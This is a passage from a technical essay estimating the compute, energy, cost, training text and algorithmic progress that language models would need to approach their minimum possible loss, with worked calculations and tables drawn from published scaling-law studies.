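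These amounts cover only the share of the equipment's life that the run uses up, but the developer has to pay for the whole cluster in advance. The 2030 budget of 2 × 10^29 FLOP uses up about $40 billion of computing. If that run lasts seven months, its cluster costs about 8.6 times as much, or $340 billion. A cluster that could finish the 0.01 run within a year would cost $3 trillion (own calculations).

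Lower prices alone would cut the cost of reaching the 0.001 target to $1 trillion only if compute became 240,000 times cheaper than in 2030. If compute per dollar grows 30% a year, this would take about 47 years (1.3^47 ≈ 230,000). The 0.00002 target would take about 130 years (own calculations).

### Years

The leading system that Pilz and colleagues project for June 2030 would have 2 million chips and $200 billion worth of hardware. It would be as fast as 20 million H100s, which equals all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Running all year at 40% utilization, it would do 5 × 10^29 FLOP, so it would complete the 2030 budget in five months. It would reach the 0.01 target in 6 years, the 0.001 target in 2.4 million years and the 0.00002 target in 8 quadrillion years (own calculations).

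Nobody would run a single job for six years, because waiting for better hardware is faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems became 2.5 times as fast each year between 2019 and 2025, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. If this continued to 2033, the leading system would be 16 times as fast as the 2030 one and would finish the six-year job in less than five months (own calculation).

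If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, as they have in recent years, they will reach the 0.001 target about 11 years after 2030, in 2041. If they grow only as fast as the leading systems, 2.5-fold a year, they will take about 17 years, until 2047. The number of years is ln(target / budget) / ln(growth rate). The target is 6 million times the budget, and ln(6,000,000) ≈ 15.6, which gives 15.6 / 1.39 ≈ 11 years and 15.6 / 0.92 ≈ 17 years (own calculations).

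Those dates look close because exponential growth covers huge factors quickly, but they require the growth to continue through every intermediate size. If a cluster gets four times faster each year while its chips become 40% more energy-efficient, it needs 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9 times as much power each year. Starting from 9 GW in 2030, it would take just under six years to use as much electricity as the whole world generates today. Its hardware would cost $200 billion in 2030 and 3.1 times as much each year after that, reaching a year's world output at about the same time. The gap to the minimum loss would then be about 0.004 nats. If the cluster got 2.5 times faster each year instead, it would reach both limits after about ten years, with a gap of about 0.003 nats (own calculations).

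If the cluster could keep growing until it reached the 0.001 target, it would use about 380 times the world's present electricity supply on reaching it in 2041, or about 50 times on reaching it in 2047. Slower growth needs less power because the chips have more time to improve, although physical limits may stop them from improving for that long.

Communication delays between chips would also slow the 0.001 run, which needs 12,000 times as much compute as the largest run these delays might allow in nine months. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters and batches stay the same size, the minimum training time grows roughly as compute to the power 2/3. The 0.001 run would then take at least 12,000^(2/3) × 9 months ≈ 390 years, however many chips the developer had (own calculation).

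### All three targets

Each range in the table runs from the replicated fit to the original fit (own calculations). The calculations use 2.5 × 10^12 useful FLOP per joule, 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and current world totals for electricity and economic output.

| | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.001 | Gap of 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^30 to 3.1 × 10^32 | 1.2 × 10^36 to 8.9 × 10^38 | 4.1 × 10^45 to 8.4 × 10^49 |
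| Energy (joules) | 1.2 × 10^18 to 1.2 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^33 to 3.4 × 10^37 |
| Years of world electricity | 0.01 to 1.1 | 4,400 to 3.3 million | 1.5 × 10^13 to 3.1 × 10^17 |
| H100-equivalents running for one year | 120 million to 12 billion | 4.8 × 10^13 to 3.6 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^27 |
| Cost in dollars | 600 billion to 62 trillion | 2.4 × 10^17 to 1.8 × 10^20 | 8.2 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^31 |
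| Years of world output | 0.005 to 0.6 | 2,200 to 1.6 million | 7.5 × 10^12 to 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Years on the leading system of 2030 | 6 to 620 | 2.4 million to 1.8 billion | 8.2 × 10^15 to 1.7 × 10^20 |
| Years of fourfold growth after 2030 | 2 to 5 | 11 to 16 | 27 to 34 |
| Years of 2.5-fold growth after 2030 | 3 to 8 | 17 to 24 | 41 to 52 |

The two fits don't cover every possibility, but even the lowest estimate for the 0.001 target would use 48 years of world electricity and cost $2.6 quadrillion, or 24 years of world output (own calculations). That estimate, 1.3 × 10^34 FLOP, comes from the least-squares fit by Czech and colleagues.

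### How much money is available

The leading labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Only a small part of this goes to any one training run. Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, but at 1.4 to 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size of the largest in 2026, costs $500 million to $700 million in compute (own calculation). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, but that appears to include all its research, not just final runs. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax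 and Z.ai.

Most of the money for data centres comes from the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud and internet companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of which pays for future capacity and maintaining existing systems. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

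The hyperscalers have paid for this mainly out of their own earnings. Epoch AI fitted trends to their quarterly accounts from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found that capital spending grew about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew 23%. If these trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already done so by June 2026, and Microsoft's would in 2028. After that, the companies can spend their savings, borrow or sell new shares.

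Money doesn't seem to be an immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at how Anthropic has paid for its expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier labs from adding compute, although they plan projects worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. FactSet (2026) reports that analysts expect hyperscaler spending to grow fastest in 2026 and more slowly within a few years, but the companies have repeatedly raised their plans. Alphabet, for example, raised its 2026 plan from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion.

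Even the largest investment forecasts are too small for the 0.001 target. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. From this figure and a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data centre demand, The Information reports that the investment needed by 2030 could approach $7 trillion. If all of that money went to a single training run, with exclusive use of the equipment until it wore out, the run would use 3.5 × 10^31 FLOP at 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar and end with a gap of 0.0065. Spending a year of world output on the run would bring the gap to 0.004 (own calculations).

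Epoch AI thinks that if total AI investment is already about $1 trillion in 2027, it can keep growing fast enough for the labs only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A much larger world economy would make these costs smaller relative to output, but it would have to be 2,200 times its present size for the 0.001 run to cost one year's output at 2030 prices.

### An earlier forecast of this kind

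Similar calculations have been wrong before. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching low error rates on well-known AI tests. They collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and finding names in text. For each test, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate against the logarithm of the compute.

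For ImageNet, an image classification test, the line had a slope of −0.11, so compute grew as roughly the ninth power of 1/error. Halving the error took about 500 times as much compute, with a range of 130 to 15,000 times based on the power's 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9 (own calculations). Many papers didn't report how much computation their models used, so for the other tests Thompson and colleagues multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time. This gave a power of 7.7 for question answering and about 50 for object detection, translation and finding names in text.

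They extended the lines to lower error rates and converted the compute into dollars and carbon emissions using 2020 hardware (compute converted here from billions of operations to FLOP):

| Test | Error in 2020 | Target error | Compute (FLOP) | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 11.5% | 5% | 10^28 | 100 billion |
| ImageNet (image classification) | 11.5% | 1% | 10^37 | 10^20 |
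| MS COCO (object detection) | 46.7% | 30% | 10^32 | 10^15 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 4.6% | 1% | 10^27 | 10 billion |

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve on which compute grows exponentially as the error falls. It matched the data about as well but gave far higher costs, such as 10^19 dollars for a 5% error on ImageNet. They didn't expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that computing costs would soon hold back progress unless methods became far more efficient.

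Their cost estimates became outdated quickly. They imply about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and a dollar now buys 19 times as much. The 10^28 FLOP for an ImageNet error of 5% would therefore cost about $5 billion today instead of $100 billion. The new figure is a tenth of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 (own calculations). Developers are also willing to spend much more than in 2020. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 10^27 FLOP, the amount the table lists for a 1% error on SQuAD, but they train general language models.

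The forecast for object detection was far too pessimistic. In 2023, the Co-DETR model reduced the error on MS COCO to about 34%. According to the fitted line, this should have taken about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest training run of any kind in 2026 (own calculation). Progress on ImageNet was slower. Google's CoCa model reached an error of about 9% in 2022, still far from 5%.

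Better methods explain only part of the error in the MS COCO prediction. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, but their fitted line was wrong by a much larger factor. A more likely reason is that they compared papers that used different methods, with only rough estimates of compute. Both problems add noise, which flattens the fitted line and makes each improvement seem to take more compute. A slope of −0.02 gives a power of 50, while −0.04 would give 25.

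This problem affects the Chinchilla fits less because they come from controlled experiments. The same team trained models of different sizes with the same method and knew how much compute each one used. The fits' powers are also much lower, at 5.6 and 6.5. But these fits too describe only one way of training, and if developers find a better one, all the costs in this section will fall.

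## Would training data run out before compute does?

On current trends, training data would run out first. A compute-optimal run of about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, a fifth of the 2030 budget, would need all the good public text in the world. With the full budget of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the shortage would raise the gap to the minimum loss only from 0.0162 to 0.0168 nats per token. But on the replicated fit, even an infinitely large model trained on all that text would have a gap of about 0.011 nats, just above the largest target. Other fits put the remaining gap three to five times higher (own calculations).

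### The part of the gap that depends on data

A developer with more compute can always train a bigger model, which shrinks the model term of the loss formula, A/N^α. Shrinking the data term, B/D^β, takes more text. Once the developer is training on all the text there is, the data term stays the same however big the model gets.

The world's good public text is worth about 300 trillion training tokens, an estimate explained below. On the replicated fit, the data term is then

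2,085 / (3 × 10^14)^0.3658 = 2,085 / 198,000 ≈ 0.0106 nats.

Because the exponent is 0.3658, cutting the data term tenfold takes about 540 times as much text. The table shows how much text each target needs (own calculations):

| Target gap | Tokens at the compute-optimal split | Tokens with an infinitely large model | Multiple of 300 trillion (infinitely large model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 1.2 |
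| 0.001 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^17 | 630 |
| 0.00002 | 5.9 × 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^21 | 28 million |

A shortage of text would raise the loss only slightly at the 2030 compute budget, because a bigger model can make up for most of the missing text. The best split of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 50 trillion parameters and 670 trillion tokens. If only 300 trillion tokens are available, the same compute can train a model with 110 trillion parameters. The data term of the loss then rises from 0.0079 to 0.0106, but the model term falls from 0.0083 to 0.0063 (own calculations).

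### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimates the size of the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. Google's index has about 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the estimate to 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

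Much of this text is too poor to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, or about 50 to 200 trillion tokens (own calculation). They also counted repeated training on the same text as worth up to five times as much data. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a short article on the updated paper, puts the "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The data term is 0.016 nats at the low end of that interval and 0.007 nats at the high end (own calculations). The 300 trillion includes repetition, so it corresponds to only about 100 trillion different tokens.

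The largest training set of known size in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. On the replicated fit, the best split between model size and data for the largest run of 2026 uses about 50 trillion tokens (own calculation), a sixth of the effective stock. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expected the web to grow by at most 10% a year. They projected that a single run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, and would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers train models smaller than the compute-optimal size, the stock would run out about a year earlier.

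In the 2026 forecast of a 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP run in 2031, developers run short of data from 2027. The forecast assumes that 200 trillion unique tokens are available, perhaps half of them text, and that developers train *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Such models do best with 120 to 240 tokens per parameter in use, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A 2027 run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP would therefore ideally use 350 trillion tokens, and the 2031 run 3,000 trillion, 15 times what is available. The forecast splits this shortfall evenly between a larger model and repeated data, so the 2031 model is about four times as big as it would otherwise be and goes through its data about four times.

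### Training on the same text again

The best-known experiments on repeating training data are in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They covered more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some trained for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens.

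That 0.5% difference is negligible for most purposes, but at a loss of 2 nats it is 0.01 nats, which equals the largest target gap.

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data. For U unique tokens, each repeated R times after the first pass, it is

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))), with R* ≈ 15.

Four passes through the same text (R = 3) are equivalent to 3.7 passes through fresh text. The number of effective tokens, D′, never exceeds 16 times the number of unique tokens, U, however often the model repeats the text. With 100 trillion unique tokens, the limit would be 1,600 trillion effective tokens, which gives a data term of 0.0057 nats (own calculations), low enough for the 0.01 target.

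The limit of 16 may be too low or too high. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, finds that repeats count almost fully at first and that larger datasets can be repeated more times before repeats stop helping. If this also holds for language models, 100 trillion tokens could be usefully repeated more times than the small datasets of 2023. But the limit may be too high because the formula leaves out *overfitting*, which happens when a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss go back up in some of their own runs, including models trained for 44 passes.

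Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that includes overfitting and separates the number of unique tokens, D, from the total number the model reads, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. The three terms of h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. Unlimited training removes the second term, but a larger N shrinks the first, a/N^α, while increasing the overfitting term. So for any fixed amount of text there is a best model size, and beyond it the loss rises even with infinite compute.

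Bryant and Liu fitted this formula to nine sets of runs, including those of Muennighoff and colleagues, and used it to predict the runs with the most compute or the most data. It had a lower error than the five older formulas they tried in 16 of 18 tests. With the values they fitted to the Muennighoff runs, and 100 trillion unique tokens, the best model has about 3 trillion parameters. The size part of h is then 0.0030 and the overfitting part 0.0015, so the remaining gap is about (10.83 − 2.11) × 0.0044 ≈ 0.038 nats (own calculations). This extrapolates to more than 500 times the largest dataset in those runs, and Bryant and Liu warn that the fitted values depend on the training method.

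Overfitting also changes the best use of a budget. Muennighoff and colleagues advised spending extra compute on more passes rather than on bigger models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that beyond a certain budget, bigger models are the better use. Their formula adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. They trained the model that each formula predicted to be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Muennighoff formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Their model's loss was 0.087 nats lower (own calculation from the published perplexities). They tested only up to 16 passes and mostly with models of up to a billion parameters.

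### Unlimited compute on a fixed text

Developers can reduce overfitting by changing the training method. *Weight decay* pulls every parameter towards zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorize. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, took this further. They fixed the text at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go if compute were free. Here is what they tried:

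- *The standard method.* They tuned the number of passes and the size of the model. Past a certain point, more of either made the loss worse. The best loss was 3.75.
- *Stronger weight decay.* They tuned weight decay for each model size and ended up at about 30 times the usual value for the largest models. The loss then kept falling as models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.
- *Ensembles.* They trained several models on the same text with different random choices and averaged their predictions. The models learn partly different things from the text, so the average beats any one of them. For infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated a loss of 3.17.

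The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the ensembles. If the same factor applied to the world's text, ensembles trained on 300 trillion effective tokens would match the standard method trained on 1,550 trillion, and the data term in the replicated fit would fall from 0.0106 to 0.0058 (own calculation). The standard method already repeats its text, so this gain is beyond what repetition provides.

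But the loss also has to fall fast enough as the amount of text grows. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the limiting losses. The curve's floor is between 1.89 and 1.96 for all three methods, and the gap above it shrinks slowly, in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power of −0.23 to −0.24. They note that the floors should be equal if every method would reach the entropy of text given infinite data and compute. Starting from a limiting loss of 3.17 at 200 million tokens, the loss on this curve would still be 0.05 to 0.06 nats above the floor at 100 trillion tokens (own calculation).

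The table compares the fits. The two Chinchilla fits assume that the model reads each token once, so their gaps are for 300 trillion effective tokens. The other two fits include the effect of repetition, so theirs are for 100 trillion unique tokens. All the figures assume unlimited compute (own calculations):

| Fit | Gap left by the stock of text | Tokens for 0.01 | Tokens for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
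| Replicated Chinchilla fit | 0.011 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^17 |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.031 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Bryant and Liu, Muennighoff runs | 0.038 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Kim and colleagues, ensembles | 0.05–0.06 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^21 |

The baseline is the most optimistic of the four. The spread comes partly from differences in text, tokens and training methods. Lovelace and colleagues showed how much these matter. Parameters fitted to the Chinchilla experiments explained only 71% of the variation among the Muennighoff runs that read their text once, but refitting the same formula to those runs explained 99%. The last row also extrapolates the furthest, from 1.6 billion tokens to 100 trillion, on a curve through four points.

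### Text written by models

Models can produce as much text as anyone wants. OpenAI's models were reportedly already generating 100 billion words a day when Villalobos and colleagues updated their paper. But training on such *synthetic* text may not take a model towards the same minimum.

A model trained only on another model's output generally doesn't get closer to the minimum loss on real data than that other model did. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a generator has learned a probability of 63.3%, a new model that sees only the generator's tosses will also learn 63.3%. Its loss on the real coin will be 0.01 nats above the minimum, however many tosses it sees. If half the tosses come from the real coin, the model learns about 66.7% and the gap falls to 0.0026 nats (own calculations), because only the real tosses add information about the coin.

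Synthetic text can still help a model learn more from a limited amount of real text. Kim and colleagues trained eight models with 300 million parameters each on 200 million tokens, had the ensemble generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of the new and original text. This model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the original text alone. Even text generated by a single 300-million-parameter model could be used to train a better model, as long as the training data also included the original text.

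*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses about 700 training runs to estimate a separate loss floor for each of several data mixtures. Every mixture of synthetic text with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had a lower fitted floor than Common Crawl alone. The mixture of one third rephrased high-quality text and two thirds Common Crawl had the lowest. This is good evidence that mixing in synthetic text doesn't ruin a model in a single round of training, but weaker evidence that it brings a model closer to the entropy of human text, because the floors are uncertain extrapolations.

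In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply information that the generator lacks. For example, developers can generate many programs and keep those that pass their tests. Epoch AI thinks this might extend to other fields where checking is easier than writing. But a checker shows whether an answer is right, while the loss on web text depends on what people write, including their mistakes. A model trained only on correct proofs might become excellent at mathematics and still be far from the minimum loss on web text.

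Generating a good synthetic dataset would take about as much compute as training the new model on it, according to a rough calculation by Epoch AI. Halving the compute left for training would make the gap to the minimum loss about 13% larger on the replicated fit (own calculation).

### Images, video and private text

The internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counts each image or second of video as about 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. Its high estimate for 2030 is about 20 quadrillion tokens. To get there, Epoch AI starts with 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, doubles them to allow for growth, discards 80% as poor quality and repeats the rest ten times.

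Image models predict different things from text models, so their loss has a different floor, and it is unclear how much image tokens would reduce the loss on text. If they don't help at all, the data term stays at 0.0106. If each is as useful as a text token, the data term falls to about 0.002 under the high estimate (own calculation). Evidence from code is encouraging but indirect. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, but they measured performance on language tasks, not loss.

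Private messages and closed social media hold perhaps another 2 quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they say it would gravely violate users' privacy.

### What the shortage does to the three targets

On the replicated fit, the compute needed to reach the 0.01 target depends heavily on the amount of text. With 300 trillion effective tokens, no amount of compute is enough. With 400 trillion, the data term is 0.0095, which leaves 0.0005 for the model term, so the model needs 1.6 × 10^17 parameters and the run takes 3.9 × 10^32 FLOP. With 1,000 trillion, the run takes 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP, compared with 3.0 × 10^30 when text is unlimited (own calculations, which treat every effective token as fresh text). A modest gain in data, from images or from ensembles, could therefore determine whether this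 target can be reached. On the other three fits in the comparison above, the target needs at least 40 times today's stock.

Even 20 quadrillion tokens would be only about a ninth of what the 0.001 target requires on the most optimistic fit. Developers could not close the gap by paying people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people, each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would write 70 trillion words a year. At that pace, all 8 billion people alive would need nearly three years to write enough text for the 0.001 target, and about 120,000 years for the 0.00002 target (own calculations).

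## Can better training methods replace the missing compute?

Better methods might bring a network within 0.01 nats of the minimum loss on the 2030 budget, but probably not within 0.001. Researchers estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, 14 years of progress would make up for the 6-million-fold shortage of compute at the 0.001 target (own calculation). But much of the measured saving came from the switch to transformers, which the baseline curve already includes, or from better training text, which raises test scores without necessarily bringing the loss closer to its minimum. To reach 0.001 on the 2030 budget, developers would probably need a method that makes the loss curve more than twice as steep.

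### Lower curves and steeper curves

On the baseline curve, the gap is a × C^(−k), where C is the training compute. A better method can lower a or raise k.

A method that reaches every loss with a third of the compute shrinks the gap from a × C^(−k) to a × (3C)^(−k), as if the developer had used three times as much compute. The physical compute multiplied by the savings factor, here 3C, is called the *effective compute*. On the replicated fit, a threefold saving shrinks the gap by 18% for small and large runs alike, since 3^(−0.178) ≈ 0.82. The method lowers a but leaves k unchanged, so the next tenfold cut in the gap still takes 406,000 times as much compute (own calculations).

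A method that raises the exponent k saves more compute the larger the run is. Suppose two methods leave the same gap at 10^24 FLOP, but one has a k 10% higher. At 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the other method would need 3.4 times as much compute to match it. To reach the 0.001 target, the method with the higher k needs one-twelfth as much compute as the other (own calculations).

### How fast methods have improved

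The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted the Chinchilla formula to the test losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper multiplied the model size and the amount of data in the formula by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, usually rounded to three, and about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023.

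Newer estimates disagree widely:

- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained the public model recipes of 2019 to 2025 on the public text collections of the same years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They compared the compute needed for the same score on a set of ten fairly easy tests. It fell 1.57-fold a year, or 1.24-fold with better models alone and 1.51-fold with better text alone.
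- Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt the savings of 2012 to 2023 from their own experiments and arrived at 2.1-fold a year.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works backwards from the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The result is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37.
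- Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It appears in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and includes gains from the training that follows pretraining.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

The table shows how many years of progress would replace the missing compute for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The count starts in 2022 because the baseline curve describes that year's methods. The last column shows the gap the run would leave with 2030 methods if every saving lowered the constant (own calculations).

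| Savings per year | Source | Years for 0.01 | Years for 0.001 | Years for 0.00002 | Gap with 2030 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24-fold | Patel and Han, models only | 12.5 | 73 | 175 | 0.012 |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, models and text | 6.0 | 35 | 83 | 0.0085 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.6 | 21 | 51 | 0.0056 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.5 | 14 | 34 | 0.0034 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.2 | 6.8 | 16 | 0.0006 |

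At tenfold a year, the 2030 run would already beat the 0.001 target. That isn't credible, partly because the higher rates rest on so little data. One common method tracks how much training compute models at a given level of capability used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, so applied to this pair, the method would give a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold a year.

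### Why the trend can't simply be extended

The estimate by Ho and colleagues may be heavily biased. It divides the yearly improvement in loss by the exponent that relates loss to data, so an exponent that is too small makes progress look too fast. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues estimate this exponent at about 0.04, while controlled experiments give 0.37. This could happen if labs with better methods choose to use less data. As a first guess, Whitfill suggests that the rate is about nine times too high on a log scale. Progress would then be 1.13-fold a year instead of threefold, and reaching the 0.001 target would take about 130 years (own calculations). The bias could also run the other way, if the labs with the most data also have the best methods.

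A second problem is that the savings depend on what you compare with. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and *LSTMs*, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a gap of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer's curve is therefore steeper, with an exponent of 0.093 compared with about 0.067 for the LSTM (own calculation). But removing four later improvements from the transformer hardly changed its exponent.

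They extrapolated these curves to the budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and obtained a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012:

- 352-fold from the switch from LSTMs to transformers
- 3.7-fold from the better split between model size and text that Hoffmann and colleagues found
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The baseline curve already assumes transformers with the better split, so only the 2.6-fold saving would be additional. It would reduce the 2030 run's gap from 0.016 to 0.014 (own calculation). These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

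If most of the savings came from a steeper curve, they grew mainly because budgets grew. In that case, a developer who kept the budget at 2 × 10^29 FLOP couldn't get another threefold saving each year by waiting. Ho and colleagues warned against extending their trend, and noted that they had no direct evidence of a saving as large as 22,000-fold.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, although new optimizers and architectures have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's experiment supports this for small models. But improving the data mostly means filtering out poor text, which changes the mixture the model trains on. The model may then score higher on tests without predicting ordinary web text any better. The 1.24-fold rate for models alone is therefore the best guide to the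 gap, though it too comes from test scores. It may be too low for large runs, because Patel and Han worked at small scale. They think better models were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible.

### The Scaling Paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that better methods haven't changed the basic problem. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, starts from the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, on which halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. Each year, compute has grown fourfold and better methods have made it go three times further, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. But Ord says that better methods only lower the constant that multiplies the compute needed for a given quality. If improving quality took exponentially more compute before, it still does after a year of progress, with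 a constant one third as large.

Ord's figures overstate how steeply the compute cost rises, because Kaplan and colleagues' curve has no floor. He also notes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law and concludes that scaling is even worse than it looks, but a floor produces such a bend. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained small transformers to predict images and chess moves, and found that a power law fitted well once they subtracted the floor. Once the floor is included, halving the gap to it takes 49 times as much compute, rather than a million times as much. Ord's main argument still holds, because cutting compute threefold doesn't change that factor of 49.

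His evidence that the exponent has stayed the same is weaker. The threefold rate comes from a model that assumes constant exponents. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with exponents that change over time, which predicted the losses of models left out of the fit almost as well, so the historical data aren't enough to determine whether the exponents changed.

Other replies concern what the returns are worth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query could solve a research problem that a $100 query couldn't. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, participants discuss whether better models earn enough to cover their rising cost. These questions matter for AI companies, but answering them doesn't make the gap smaller. The thread also makes the more relevant point that nobody knows whether there will be good new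 ideas for scaling. Ord agrees that a learning method with much better returns may exist, since people learn without reading the whole internet.

### What determines the exponent?

In theoretical models, the exponent depends largely on the data. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) studies a simple network that combines fixed random features of its input. The data's *spectrum* lists how much the inputs vary in each direction, from largest to smallest. Ordinary training learns the high-variance directions first. If the spectrum falls steeply, most directions stay unlearned and extra parameters help little. As the spectrum went from nearly flat to very steep, the exponent for model size dropped from 0.30 to 0.01.

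The choice of optimizer can change this. Some optimizers rescale their updates so that the network learns all directions at a similar speed. With the spectrum that Ramani and Jain consider typical of language, the exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.16 with their stand-in for AdamW, the standard optimizer, and to 0.31 with their stand-in for Muon, a newer one. Whether this carries over to language models is unclear, because the features in their network never change. Real networks learn their own features, and Chen and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, cite a theoretical result by Bordelon and colleagues that feature learning improves the exponent on hard tasks.

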